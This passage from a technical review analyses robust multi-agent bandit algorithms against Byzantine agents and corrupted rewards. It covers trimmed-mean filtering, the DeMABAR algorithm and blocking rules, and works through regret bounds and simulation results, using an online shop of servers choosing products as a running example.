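1. It drops every neighbour whose pull count is less than its own count divided by κ, a constant that is at least 1 and less than 2.
2. If more than 2f neighbours remain, it discards the f highest and the f lowest of their averages. If 2f or fewer remain, it uses none of them.
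3. It takes the plain average of its own average reward and the b reports that are left.
4. It adds a bonus of √(2g ln t / n), where n is its own number of pulls and g is a factor of at most 1 that depends on κ and b.

The agent pulls the arm with the highest total. When b = 0, g is 1 and the rule is the same as UCB1.

Suppose that f = 1 and κ = 1.5, and that a server in the online shop has shown product A 300 times, with an average of 0.54. It therefore drops any neighbour with fewer than 200 showings. Its five neighbours send these reports on A:

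| Neighbour | Showings | Average | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.57 | Discards it as the highest |
| 2 | 280 | 0.56 | Uses it |
| 3 | 210 | 0.53 | Uses it |
| 4 | 120 | 0.61 | Drops it for having too few showings |
| 5 (Byzantine) | 400 | 0 | Discards it as the lowest |

The server's estimate is (0.54 + 0.56 + 0.53)/3, or about 0.543. The Byzantine neighbour gets past the first filter by claiming 400 showings, but the claim gives it no further advantage because all retained reports have equal weight.

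The lie still lowers the estimate slightly. If neighbour 5 had reported 0.55, the server would have discarded neighbour 3's 0.53 as the lowest average and estimated 0.55. Instead, the server discarded the false 0 and kept the honest 0.53. No other false average could have pushed the estimate lower, because a trimmed mean never rises when one of the reports falls.

A false report can also survive the trimming, but only if its value falls between those of honest reports. There are at most f Byzantine neighbours, so if a false report survives, at most f − 1 of the f reports discarded at each end are false, and the agent must have discarded an honest report above the surviving one and another below it. Each surviving false report has its own pair of honest reports around it, so the estimate is a weighted average of the honest agents' averages. The estimate therefore approaches the arm's true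 mean as those averages do.

### Why agents pass on only their own averages

Each agent reports only the rewards it observed itself, so an agent receives no information from agents two links away. Many algorithms for networks of honest agents spread information further by having agents repeatedly average one another's estimates. Zhu and colleagues show that adding a trimmed mean to such an algorithm does not make it safe.

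In one example, four agents are all connected to each other, and one of them is Byzantine. An arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The Byzantine agent always sends 1/3 as its estimate. In each round, an honest agent receives three estimates, discards the highest and the lowest, and averages the middle one with its own. It then adds any change in its own average reward since the previous round.

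At the start, each honest agent has seen one reward. Half the time, its two honest neighbours have seen the same reward, and that reward is the middle estimate, which averages 1/2. Otherwise, one neighbour has 0 and the other has 1, so the false 1/3 is in the middle. The middle estimate is therefore 5/12 on average, and the agent's new estimate is (1/2 + 5/12)/2 = 11/24 on average, when it should be 1/2.

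Later rounds do not correct this error of 1/24. New rewards enter only through changes in each agent's own average, and these changes cancel out over time. The agents also keep mixing in estimates that already contain the error, and sometimes the false 1/3. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected estimate never rises above 11/24 again, and that a permanent error also arises in larger networks in which all agents are connected. If such errors reverse the order of two arms, regret can grow in proportion to T. In a simulation with ten connected agents, one of them Byzantine, this appeared to happen to two earlier algorithms even after Zhu and colleagues added trimming to them.

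Their own algorithm avoids the problem because an agent never uses an old estimate to compute a new one. A lie can distort the estimate in one round, but in the next round the agent starts again from its neighbours' averages, and the averages from honest neighbours become more precise over time.

Repeated trimming has a longer history in consensus problems, where the nodes of a network start with different values and must converge on one. Each node repeatedly discards the f largest and f smallest values it receives and averages the rest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) traces this method to approximate agreement. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) proves that the honest nodes converge if the network is (2f + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of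 nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose the nodes form two large groups, and each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to one node in the other. Every node in one group starts at 0, and every node in the other starts at 1. With f = 1, each node discards the value from the other group as an outlier, so the two groups never converge, even if all the nodes are honest.

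Zhu and colleagues need no such condition, because bandit learners do not have to agree on a value. Two groups of servers that discarded each other's reports would each still learn from their own visitors that A is the better product.

### A gain of at most a constant factor

The regret bound for each honest agent is that of UCB1 with the main term multiplied by g. If g changes during the run, its highest values late in the run determine the bound. For an agent that retains at least one neighbour's report,

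g = κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)².

With κ = 1 and two retained reports, g is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/9, or about 0.44. As b grows, g approaches 0.25. The table applies this to the two-product shop, assuming that b stays the same. For that shop, the main term of UCB1's bound is about 1,105 lost clicks over a million visitors.

| Retained reports (b) | g for κ = 1 | Lost clicks | g for κ = 1.5 | Lost clicks |
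|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,105 | 1 | 1,105 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 691 | 0.81 | 898 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 491 | 0.61 | 675 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 353 | 0.47 | 514 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 292 | 0.40 | 437 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 276 | 0.38 | 414 |

Cooperation therefore reduces the bound by at most a factor of four, however many neighbours an agent has. If 21 honest agents shared all their rewards, each agent's share of the same bound would be about 53 clicks.

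A larger κ lets more neighbours through the first filter, but these neighbours may have fewer pulls and so less precise averages. This is why g is higher for κ = 1.5 at the same b. At κ = 2 and b = 1, g would be 1, and the agent would gain nothing from its neighbour.

The floor of 0.25 comes from a cautious step in the proof. When Zhu and colleagues rewrite the estimate as a weighted average of honest averages, they allow for a single neighbour's average having half of the total weight, and the square of one half is 0.25. But each surviving lie has its own pair of honest reports, so no honest report can have a weight above 1/(b + 1). A tighter calculation would bring g close to κ/(b + 1) plus some allowance for the small shift that lies can still cause. For κ = 1 and b = 20, the first term is about 0.05. The agents can benefit from this only if the algorithm is changed too, because g also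 sets the size of the bonus and so determines how much they explore.

### Why 3f + 1 neighbours should be enough

The guarantee that no agent does worse than UCB1 does not ensure that any agent does better. For the group as a whole to gain, Zhu and colleagues require every agent to have at least 3f + 1 neighbours.

Some honest agent has pulled a given arm the fewest times. Its honest neighbours have all pulled the arm at least as often, so their reports all pass the first filter. At most f of its 3f + 1 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least 2f + 1 reports are honest. Trimming removes 2f reports, so at least one remains and this agent's g is below 1. Since no other agent has a g above 1, the sum over the group is lower than if each agent worked alone.

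This shows that some agent benefits at every moment, but not necessarily the same one each time. If the agents take turns at having the fewest pulls, each may have g = 1 at some late point in the run, and then none of their individual bounds improves. The proof sums g over the agents at each moment and then takes the maximum over time, but the individual bounds require taking each agent's maximum over time before summing, so the theorem does not quite follow. It probably holds in most cases, because honest agents that face the same arms tend to have similar pull counts, and a κ somewhat above 1 then lets most honest neighbours through.

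Zhu and colleagues also derive a lower bound. As Hu and colleagues restate it, an honest agent's regret is at least of order

Σ_k log(T) / ((1 − 2α)|N_i|Δ_k),

where |N_i| is the number of agents in its neighbourhood, including itself. The factor (1 − 2α)|N_i| is roughly the number of reports that remain after trimming. The argument assumes that the agent discards 2f reports, so it does not cover every possible algorithm. With 50 agents in the neighbourhood and α = 0.1, it allows regret to be 40 times lower than a lone learner's, far beyond the factor of four in the upper bound.

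If the links change from round to round, the gain can almost vanish. Suppose that in each round, every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours with probability p. For any p below 1, the proven advantage over agents working alone is only a constant independent of T, because a single late round with too few neighbours can return g to 1.

### Simulations of the two filters

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used four arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The Byzantine agents reported average rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which made the second arm look best. They also copied the pull counts of a randomly chosen honest agent. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

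In the first test, one of five agents was Byzantine, and each one-way link existed with probability 0.8. All four honest agents had lower regret than UCB1, although most networks generated this way do not give every agent the required four neighbours. Regret did not consistently rise or fall as κ increased.

The second test had ten agents, two of them Byzantine. In fixed networks, more links led to lower regret, and even with few links the agents did no worse than UCB1. But when the links changed every round, they sometimes did worse, contrary to the theorem. With f = 2, each agent needs at least seven neighbours, and even if each link exists with probability 0.8, all ten agents have that many in only about 5% of rounds.

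Another test compared two kinds of changing network, both with ten agents and an average of 4.5 neighbours each. In one, every honest agent always had at least the four neighbours required for f = 1, while in the other, the links were entirely random. Zhu and colleagues attribute the considerable difference in results to the guaranteed minimum number of neighbours.

They also simulated ten advertising firms choosing among 20 advertisements. In one attack, the dishonest firms added random errors to their averages. In the other, the dishonest firms knew everything about the system. For the best advertisement, they sent each honest firm the second-lowest average among the reports that had passed that firm's first filter. For every other advertisement, they sent the second-highest. Regret was almost the same under both attacks. Zhu and colleagues describe the second attack as the most damaging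 one possible, but a report of 0 for the best advertisement would lower a trimmed mean at least as much.

The bonus in the theory seems to be larger than necessary. Regret fell substantially when the agents used a bonus about a third as large, √(g ln t / (4n)), though no proof covers this version. With 20 arms, agents that used the two filters without a bonus also did better than the original algorithm, but with four arms they did worse.

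### DeMABAR, an algorithm for both threats

Hu and colleagues designed DeMABAR (Decentralized Multi-Agent Bandit Algorithm with Robustness) to withstand corrupted rewards as well as Byzantine agents. It keeps the trimmed mean but replaces UCB with BARBAR's method, which never permanently eliminates an arm.

An agent's neighbourhood consists of the agent itself and all agents at most w links away. Write v_i for the size of the smallest neighbourhood of any agent within agent i's neighbourhood, and v_min for the smallest in the whole network. The agents all start and finish each epoch together, and each epoch is about four times as long as the one before. In epoch m, agent i does the following:

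1. It has an estimated gap Δ̂ for each arm from the epoch before, with a minimum of 2^(−(m−1)). It plans λ · min(16/Δ̂², 4^(m−1)) / ((1 − 2α)v_i) pulls of each arm, where λ = 512 ln(2MT).
2. It gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. In each round, it draws an arm at random, in proportion to the planned pulls.
3. At the end of the epoch, it sends out its total reward and planned pulls for each arm. The agents relay these messages over up to w links.
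4. For each arm, it drops reports with too few planned pulls and then trims equally at both ends until about a share 1 − 2α of the neighbourhood's reports remains. It averages these and computes new gaps.

The agents in a neighbourhood share the exploration, because the planned pulls shrink as v_i grows. Two honest agents may estimate different gaps for the same arm, but with high probability the estimates differ by at most a factor of four. Because the number of pulls needed depends on the square of the gap, the factor of 16 in step 1 ensures that an honest neighbour's plan meets the agent's requirement.

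The agents need more information in advance than those in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. To keep their epochs equally long, they have to know the number of rounds, the number of agents and v_min, which depends on the whole network. But they communicate only at the end of an epoch. In a million rounds, ten agents would each send their own results at most about 16 times, whereas agents in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm send a report after every round.

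In step 4, an agent may discard its own report. Zhu and colleagues always keep the agent's own average, which is sensible when only other agents can be wrong, but harmful when the agent's own rewards may be false. For example, suppose ten servers are all connected and the adversary corrupts only the tenth server's rewards, so that its average is 0 for A and 1 for B. The other nine have correct averages of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. With α = 0.1, the tenth server in DeMABAR discards the lowest and highest reports for each option, including its own, and estimates 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

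In the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues with f = 1, the same server keeps seven of its nine neighbours' reports and adds its own. Its estimates are (7 × 0.55 + 0)/8 = 0.481 for A and (7 × 0.45 + 1)/8 = 0.519 for B. It would therefore prefer B even if all its neighbours had correct records and reported them truthfully.

### When the corruption term disappears

Let β be the largest share of any agent's neighbours whose rewards the adversary corrupts. The guarantee depends on whether β exceeds α, the share that the algorithm allows for. The exploration term is

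E_i = 1/(1 − 2α) · (Σ_k log²(MT)/(v_i Δ_k) + K log(MT) log(1/Δ)/(v_min Δ)),

where Δ is the smallest gap. Each agent's regret is then of the following order:

| Threat | Regret per agent |
|---|---|
| Corrupted rewards, β ≤ α | E_i |
| Corrupted rewards, β > α | E_i + C/((1 − 2α)v_min) |
| At most a share α of any honest agent's neighbours is Byzantine | E_i, with w = 1 |

The published theorem for corrupted rewards has an extra factor of log(MT) in the second part of E_i, but the proof by Hu and colleagues gives the form shown here.

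In the first case, the guarantee does not depend on C, the adversary's budget. Every corrupted report that survives the trimming falls between two reports from agents with genuine rewards, as a surviving false report does in the Byzantine case. The guarantee also covers the agents whose own rewards are corrupted.

Trimming works only if the adversary corrupts the same minority of agents throughout an epoch. If it corrupts a different agent every few rounds, it soon affects more than a share α of some neighbourhood, and the second case applies. Trimming then no longer removes the damage, but the agents can still recover as in BARBAR, and the total damage is proportional to C.

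When all agents are directly connected, v_min equals M, and the corruption term is of order C/M for fixed α. This matches the best algorithms for that setting. In a sparse network, the term can be much larger. If 20 servers form a ring and exchange messages only with direct neighbours, each neighbourhood has three members, and the term is of order C/3. Relaying messages over ten links reduces it to order C/20 but takes ten rounds at the end of each epoch.

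Because the bound contains v_min, one poorly connected agent can worsen it for everyone. If one agent in a group of 100 has only two neighbours, v_min is 3 for w = 1, even if the other agents are nearly all connected to one another.

Relaying is safe only while all agents are honest, because a Byzantine agent could alter the messages it passes on. Hu and colleagues therefore set w to 1 in the Byzantine case.

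In the Byzantine bound, regret falls in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood, which improves on the bound of Zhu and colleagues, but regret cannot keep falling this way indefinitely. If each agent pulls an arm s times and its rewards have standard deviation σ, Byzantine agents making up 30% of a large neighbourhood can shift the trimmed mean by about 0.69σ/√s, however many honest neighbours there are. In the proof, this error shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood grows, but the proof treats the weights of the honest reports as fixed, when the false reports affect which honest ones survive trimming.

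For click rates and a million rounds, the mistake matters only in neighbourhoods of several thousand agents, because λ is large enough to cover the shift in smaller ones. But a λ this large makes the algorithm slow. Ten fully connected servers using α = 1/3 would still show A and B equally often after a million visitors each, and each would lose about 50,000 clicks even without an attack.

### Tests under corruption and Byzantine attack

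In their experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced λ with 5 ln(4M²T), which for ten agents and 50,000 rounds is about 84 times smaller than the value in the theorem. The results therefore show the performance of a faster version that the theorem's guarantee does not cover. They set α to 1/3 and averaged the results over 50 runs, with 10 or 20 arms whose mean rewards lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

The first tests had ten agents who could all communicate. Whenever an agent pulled an arm with a mean above 0.5, the adversary could replace a high reward with 0, until its budget ran out. This adversary acts after the agent has chosen an arm, which makes it stronger than the one in the theorem. In one scenario, it attacked all ten agents, with budgets of 1,500 or 2,000 for 10 arms and 3,000 or 4,000 for 20 arms. In the other, it attacked only three agents, with budgets four times as large.

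DeMABAR had the lowest regret in these tests, which also included DRAA and MA-BARBAT, both designed for corrupted rewards, and agents running BARBAR alone. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm had nearly linear regret, although a budget of 1,500 is only 150 per agent, or 0.3% of what an adversary could alter in 50,000 rounds. As in the attack on a lone UCB learner, the adversary rarely has to act once the good arms look bad. Trimming cannot help if the adversary attacks all the agents, because the honest reports are then wrong too. An algorithm that is robust to Byzantine agents can therefore still fail when a small share of the rewards is false.

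The results were similar in a network where agents heard only from their neighbours. DeMABAR again had the lowest regret, and Zhu and colleagues' algorithm again had linear regret when the adversary could attack every agent.

In the last tests, two agents in this network were Byzantine, and no honest agent had more than one of them as a neighbour. In one attack, the Byzantine agents reported roughly the opposite of the truth, such as 0.1 for an arm with a mean of 0.9, and inflated their pull counts. In the other, they added a random error to their reports. DeMABAR did better than the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues under both attacks, but only about as well as agents that ignored all messages and ran a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm alone.

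Hu and colleagues point out that Byzantine agents cannot affect an agent that ignores them, and suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to help. They expect DeMABAR to do much better in larger networks, but did not test this. Their bounds also suggest that cooperation helps little in a small network. DeMABAR's bound contains log²(MT)/v_i, multiplied by 3 when α = 1/3, while a lone learner's bound contains log(T). Ignoring constant factors, in a fully connected group over 50,000 rounds, DeMABAR's term is smaller only if the group has more than about 60 agents.

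## Blocking agents who recommend bad arms

When agents exchange only the names of arms, the recipient can check a recommendation by trying the arm itself and seeing what rewards it gets. It can't trim or average the messages, because they contain no numbers.

Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2020), in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits*, developed a scheme of this kind for groups in which everyone is honest. It is a version of the sticky-set scheme and runs in phases. Phase j ends at about round j^β, where β is larger than 1. With β = 2, a run of a million rounds has 1,000 phases. In each phase, an agent does the following:

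1. It runs UCB on its active arms, which are its sticky set and two others.
2. At the end of the phase, it asks a random neighbour for advice. The neighbour names the arm that it pulled most often in the phase.
3. If that arm is not already active, the agent adds it. To make room, it drops whichever of its two non-sticky arms it pulled less.

With 100 products and 20 servers, each server has five sticky products and seven active ones. A server may drop the best product by mistake, but another server has that product in its sticky set and will recommend it again. Once every server has identified the best product, the active sets stop changing. The scheme's regret is of order (K/H) log(T)/Δ. Chawla and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on K and H, even if every agent sees all the others' rewards.

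### One Byzantine agent is enough to undo the gain

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, an earlier paper by Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, proves that a single Byzantine agent can bring regret back to order K log(T)/Δ just by recommending arms at random, however many honest agents there are.

Suppose one Byzantine server joins the 20 honest ones. Each honest server consults it after about one phase in 20, or about 158 times in ten million rounds. If the Byzantine server never repeats a recommendation, it can name all 95 products outside the honest server's sticky set. Once the best product has spread, the honest servers recommend only that product, which is already active. A bad product therefore stays active until the Byzantine server names another. The honest server has rarely tried the bad product, so its UCB bonus is large, and the server needs on the order of log(T)/Δ² pulls to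 reject it. In the long run, the honest server makes this many pulls of every bad product, as it would if it worked alone.

Blocking limits the damage from Byzantine agents. Hu and colleagues attribute this protection to the division of arms among agents, but the scheme of Chawla and colleagues divides the arms in the same way, and one Byzantine agent defeats it.

### Ignoring an adviser until time t²

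The 2020 paper adds a blocking rule to the scheme. If an agent receives a recommendation at the end of phase j − 1 and the recommended arm is not the one it pulls most in phase j, it blocks the adviser until phase j^η, where η is larger than 1. With η = 2, a block that starts at round t ends at about round t², so an adviser blocked at round 1,000 cannot advise the same recipient again until about round 1,000,000.

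The length of a block depends on when it starts, not on how often the agent has recommended bad arms. The paper compares the rule to the policies of websites such as Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations. The algorithm also blocks repeat offenders for longer each time, but only because each block starts later than the last.

Permanent blocks would be dangerous because honest agents also give bad advice early in a run. An honest adviser may have only bad arms to choose from, or may pick the wrong one because it has too few samples. The recipient may also get low rewards from a good arm by chance. If it then blocked the adviser permanently, it could lose access to the only agent that knows the best arm.

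Short blocks would let Byzantine agents give too much bad advice. If every block lasted 1,000 rounds, a Byzantine agent could recommend up to 1,000 bad arms to the same recipient in a million rounds. If a block that started at round t ended at round 2t, the agent could recommend about 20, and this number would grow with log T. If the block ends at round t² instead, an agent that gives bad advice at round 10 can do so again at rounds 100 and 10,000, but not again until round 100,000,000.

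### The three regimes of the proof

The early regime lasts until every honest agent has the best arm active and pulls it more than any other. Until then, honest agents may block one another, including the agent that has the best arm in its sticky set. But a block made in round t ends by about round t², and the paper assumes that all agents can contact each other, so each honest agent soon consults the agent with the best arm. The expected length of this regime does not depend on T, so the regime adds only a constant to the regret.

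From then on, every recommendation of a bad arm leads to a block. The intermediate regime runs until round T^(1/K). The proof concedes that Byzantine agents may get every bad arm tried during this time. Even so, exploring K arms for T^(1/K) rounds costs only about

K log(T^(1/K))/Δ = log(T)/Δ,

which is the cost of one bad arm over the whole run. With 100 arms, T^(1/K) is below 2 unless T exceeds 10³⁰, so this regime never occurs in a realistic run. The proof needs it only because the theorem covers every T.

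In the late regime, a Byzantine agent can recommend bad arms at about rounds T^(1/K), T^(2/K), T^(4/K) and so on, reaching T after about log₂ K steps, or seven for 100 arms. The earlier recommendations add less regret. UCB needs about log(t)/Δ² pulls to reject an arm by round t, and log(√T) is half of log T, so an arm that an honest agent tries only before round √T adds half as much regret as one it tries until round T. In total, each Byzantine agent adds at most about three bad arms' worth of regret when η = 2, however large K is.

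The regret of each honest agent is therefore of order

(B + K/H) log(T)/Δ,

plus a term that does not grow with T. The paper's authors suspect that the linear dependence on B is unavoidable, because a Byzantine agent can behave honestly until late in the run. An algorithm that blocked such agents earlier would also have to block honest ones.

### A hundred products and five Byzantine servers

With K = 100 arms, H = 20 honest servers and B = 5 Byzantine servers, the factor B + K/H is 10. The factor is 100 for a lone learner and 5 for 20 honest servers with no Byzantine ones.

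These factors leave out constants. If all bad arms have the same gap and η = 2, the part of the full bound that grows with T is

4c · (3(B + 2) + K/H + 1) · log(T)/Δ,

where c sets the size of the UCB bonus, √(c log t / s). The expression in the inner brackets is 27 in this example, compared with 99 for a lone learner with the same c, so the guaranteed improvement is a factor of 3.7 and not 10.

Zhu and colleagues object that both this bound and the 2022 bound require c > 2. UCB1 uses c = 2, so its bound has a coefficient of 8 for each bad arm, while the blocking algorithms have a coefficient of 4c, which is larger than 8. If every agent explores all the arms, the blocking algorithms have worse bounds than UCB1 alone.

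That objection concerns a case where the agents do not divide the work, but the scheme's gain comes from dividing it. When the agents do divide the work, the larger constant reduces the gain but does not necessarily remove it. With c = 4, the value both papers use in their experiments, the example gives 16 × 27 = 432 for blocking and 8 × 99 = 792 for UCB1 alone. The blocking bound is higher than the UCB1 bound when there are 13 or more Byzantine servers.

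The term that does not grow with T is a more serious weakness of the 2020 guarantee. When β = η = 2, it contains (S/Δ²)⁸, where S is the size of the sticky sets. With S = 5 and a gap of Δ = 0.1, that factor is about 4 × 10²¹, which makes the bound too large to be useful for a run of a million rounds. The evidence for blocking at such horizons comes from simulations.

### Why honest agents need no majority

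The bound depends on the number of honest agents only through K/H, and B matters only relative to the number of arms. With 10,000 arms, 10 honest agents and 1,000 Byzantine ones, the factor B + K/H is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for a lone learner. The honest agents therefore gain from cooperating even though they make up only about 1% of the group. The theorem does not require Byzantine agents to be few relative to honest ones, although Zhu and colleagues write that these methods outperform a lone learner only under that condition.

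Each honest agent judges advice by its own rewards, as in the model of Awerbuch and Kleinberg, so Byzantine agents cannot outvote a single adviser who recommends the best arm, no matter how many of them there are. They can only cause the honest agent to waste pulls on bad arms, and blocking limits the number of wasted pulls.

The scheme can still fail if no honest agent has the best arm in its sticky set. If 25 servers divide 100 products equally and five of the servers are Byzantine, the chance of this is one in five. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* suggests that each agent instead draw about (K/H) log(1/δ) arms at random for its sticky set, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For δ = 1% and 20 honest servers, that is 23 products each instead of five, which raises the factor from 10 to 28. The agents need a lower bound on H to choose this size, but they do not need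 to know B.

### Simulations with direct contact between all agents

The 2020 paper tested blocking with 25 honest agents and either 10 or 15 Byzantine ones, all able to contact each other. Each test had 75 or 100 arms. In the synthetic tests, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.95, the second-best had 0.85, and the rest had means spread at random below 0.85. In other tests, the arms were films from the MovieLens dataset, and a rating of four or five stars counted as a reward of 1.

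After 100,000 rounds, average regret with blocking was 40% to 46% of the regret without blocking in the synthetic tests, and 48% to 65% in the film tests. Changing η from 2 to 3 or 4 made little difference. In the main synthetic test, with 100 arms and 10 Byzantine agents, the algorithm did better than agents working alone and came closer to an ideal version in which honest agents knew from the start whom to block.

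Byzantine agents either recommended random arms or used their knowledge of everyone's records to recommend the inactive bad arm that the recipient had pulled least. The second strategy can make the recipient lose the best arm for a while. An arm with few pulls has a large exploration bonus, so UCB may pull it more than any other arm in the next phase. If the best arm is not in the recipient's sticky set, the best arm is then the less-pulled of the two extra arms, and the recipient drops it when the next new recommendation arrives. The researchers believe this caused a temporary jump in regret around round 60,000 for the algorithm without blocking.

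### Honest agents who block each other

When agents can contact only their neighbours, the best arm has to pass from one honest agent to the next, and blocks between honest agents can stop it. Vial and colleagues (2022) show that this can delay the best arm's spread for a time doubly exponential in the number of agents.

Their example has H honest agents in a line, an equal number of arms, and one Byzantine agent linked to all of them. The rewards are not random. With six honest agents, arm 1 always gives 1, arm 2 gives about 0.93, arm 3 gives about 0.87, and the other three give 0. Agents 4, 5 and 6 start with only the worthless arms. Each agent has one sticky arm, and β = η = 2. The attack goes as follows:

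1. For the first 255 phases, agent 4 happens to consult only the Byzantine agent, which recommends arms that agent 4 already has. No good arm reaches the right half of the line.
2. In phase 256, the Byzantine agent recommends arm 3 to agent 5. Agent 5 then consults agent 4, which honestly names a worthless arm. Agent 5 pulls arm 3 more often, so it blocks agent 4 until phase 258², or 66,564.
3. When that block ends, the Byzantine agent recommends arm 2 to agent 6. Agent 6 then consults agent 5, which still knows nothing better than arm 3. Agent 6 pulls arm 2 more often and blocks agent 5 until phase 66,566², or about 4.4 billion.

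Agent 6 cannot learn about arm 1 from its neighbour until that phase ends, at about round 2 × 10¹⁹. In a longer line, each further link stays blocked until a phase whose number is roughly the square of the previous one. The Byzantine agent needs a slightly better arm for each step, so the construction includes a series of mediocre arms with rapidly shrinking gaps between them.

The Byzantine agent causes harm here by recommending good arms. Each arm it recommends to agents 5 and 6 is better than what they had, so they never block it, but the improvement makes their honest neighbours' recommendations look bad by comparison. Sampling error does not contribute, because the rewards are fixed.

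The resulting lower bound for the last agent in the line is of order

min{log T + exp(exp(H/3)), T/log⁷ T}.

Its regret is therefore nearly linear until T is doubly exponential in H. Without blocking, news takes about H steps to travel along a line, compared with about log H through a fully connected group, which is only an exponential slowdown.

The attack also depends on chance. Agent 4 has three neighbours, so the probability that it consults only the Byzantine agent for 255 phases is about 10⁻¹²². The theorem holds because this probability does not shrink as the line grows, while the delay eventually becomes long enough to outweigh it. For six agents, this sequence of events adds a negligible amount to the expected delay. The example proves that the rule has no good general guarantee, but not that long delays are likely.

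### Blocking only after one's own choice has settled

In the line example, an honest agent always blocks its neighbour just after its own best arm has changed. The 2022 rule prevents this by requiring two conditions. At the end of phase j, an agent blocks the adviser from the previous phase only if

- it has pulled the recommended arm at most κ_j times in total, and
- its own most-pulled arm has been the same in every phase since phase θ_j.

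Both κ_j and θ_j grow with j. The period over which the agent's choice must have been stable also grows.

After a while, honest neighbours no longer meet both conditions for being blocked. Suppose agent 5 has preferred arm 3 since phase θ_j. Agent 4 has very probably consulted agent 5 since then and heard about arm 3. Any arm that agent 4 now recommends should be nearly as good as arm 3 or better, so agent 5 will pull it more than κ_j times and will not block agent 4. This argument requires two-way links, because agent 4 must be able to receive recommendations from agent 5 as well as send them.

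Old blocks between honest agents eventually expire, and word of the best arm then spreads like a rumour. The honest agents must form a connected network, because a group cut off from the best arm may never hear of it. The filtering algorithm of Zhu and colleagues does not need this condition because each of its agents explores every arm.

Write B_i for the number of Byzantine agents among agent i's neighbours. Vial and colleagues prove that the regret of agent i is of order

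(B_i + K/H) log(T)/Δ,

plus a term that does not grow with T. In the long run, only Byzantine neighbours matter. Those elsewhere in the network can still delay the spread of the best arm, but that affects only the constant term. The table applies the full bound to 100 products with equal gaps, 20 honest servers with five sticky products each, and η = 2. Its entries are multiples of 4c log(T)/Δ.

| Byzantine neighbours of a server | Bound |
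|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 42 |
| Server works alone | 99 |

A server with no Byzantine neighbours has the same bound, including constants, as in the scheme of Chawla and colleagues. The term that does not grow with T is also much smaller than in the 2020 bound. With a gap of 0.1 and all servers connected, its largest parts are of order 10⁶ instead of 10²¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

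The settings the theorem requires make the rule extremely mild, though. In one example that satisfies its conditions, κ_j is j^(1/3)/(K²S). With 100 arms and sticky sets of five, κ_j stays below 1 until about phase 10¹⁴. UCB pulls every new arm at least once, so the agents would not block anyone before about round 10²⁸. Vial and colleagues found the theoretical settings too conservative in practice and used κ_j = j^1.5 and θ_j = j − log j in their experiments.

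With those values, the stability condition mostly determines whether an agent blocks its adviser. Phase j lasts about 2j rounds, so after the first few phases an agent cannot pull a new arm j^1.5 times before it has to judge the adviser. The first condition therefore always holds for a new arm. At phase 100, the stability condition requires the agent's choice to have been the same since phase 95.

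### Tests on random networks

Vial and colleagues repeated the earlier synthetic tests with 25 honest agents, 10 Byzantine agents and 100 arms, but included each possible link with probability p. They ran 100 trials for each setting and used only networks in which the honest agents were connected. An honest agent has 10 Byzantine neighbours when p = 1, an average of 5 when p = 1/2, and an average of 2.5 when p = 1/4.

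| Share of possible links | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Lower average regret than the 2022 rule | Lower regret than without blocking or communication |
| p = 1/2 | Can do worse than no blocking | Lower regret than without blocking or communication |
| p = 1/4 | Can do worse than agents working alone | Lower regret than without blocking or communication |

When all agents were connected, the 2020 rule had the advantage of blocking Byzantine agents sooner, although its lead was not statistically significant against the more sophisticated attack. In sparser networks, the 2020 rule's blocks between honest agents slowed the spread of the best arm, and its results varied much more between trials. The 2022 rule improved as links became rarer, because honest agents then had fewer Byzantine neighbours. The 2020 rule's weakness extends beyond the line example, since these networks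 were not built to make it fail.

In a further test with p = 1/2, the Byzantine agents recommended the second-best arm until the recipient had the best arm active, then recommended bad arms. The 2022 rule had less than half the regret of the 2020 rule. The algorithm without blocking did much better than it had under the original attacks, but worse than the 2022 rule. Tests with film ratings and 15 Byzantine agents gave similar results.

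### Testing advice requires genuine rewards

An agent can test advice only if its own rewards are genuine. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper analyses blocking when an adversary corrupts those rewards, but judging by their blocking rules, false rewards could make honest agents block each other.

Suppose a server's best product so far is B, with a click rate of 0.45, and at round 1,000,000 an honest neighbour recommends A, with a click rate of 0.55. An adversary erases every click on A during the next phase, which lasts about 2,000 rounds. With c = 4, UCB shows A about 260 times before its index falls below B's, so the adversary has to erase only about 145 clicks. The server still shows B most often, and under the 2020 rule it blocks the neighbour until about round 10¹². It would do the same under the 2022 rule with the experimental settings, because its own choice has not changed.

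The server would also keep recommending B. Neighbours who already know A and receive genuine rewards would find B worse and could block the server in turn.

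## Honest agents fed false rewards compared with agents that lie

When a server in the online shop reports that nobody clicks on product A, it may be lying, or it may be honest but deceived, because an adversary erased the clicks before the server could count them. The servers that receive the report see the same number in both cases.

A Byzantine agent can imitate any deceived agent by making up the rewards that an adversary would have supplied, running the prescribed algorithm on them and sending the resulting messages. An algorithm that protects honest agents against any f Byzantine neighbours therefore also protects them when some or all of those f neighbours are deceived instead. This guarantee requires the adversary to stay with the same agents. If it moves from one agent to another, it may deceive more than f neighbours in total, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

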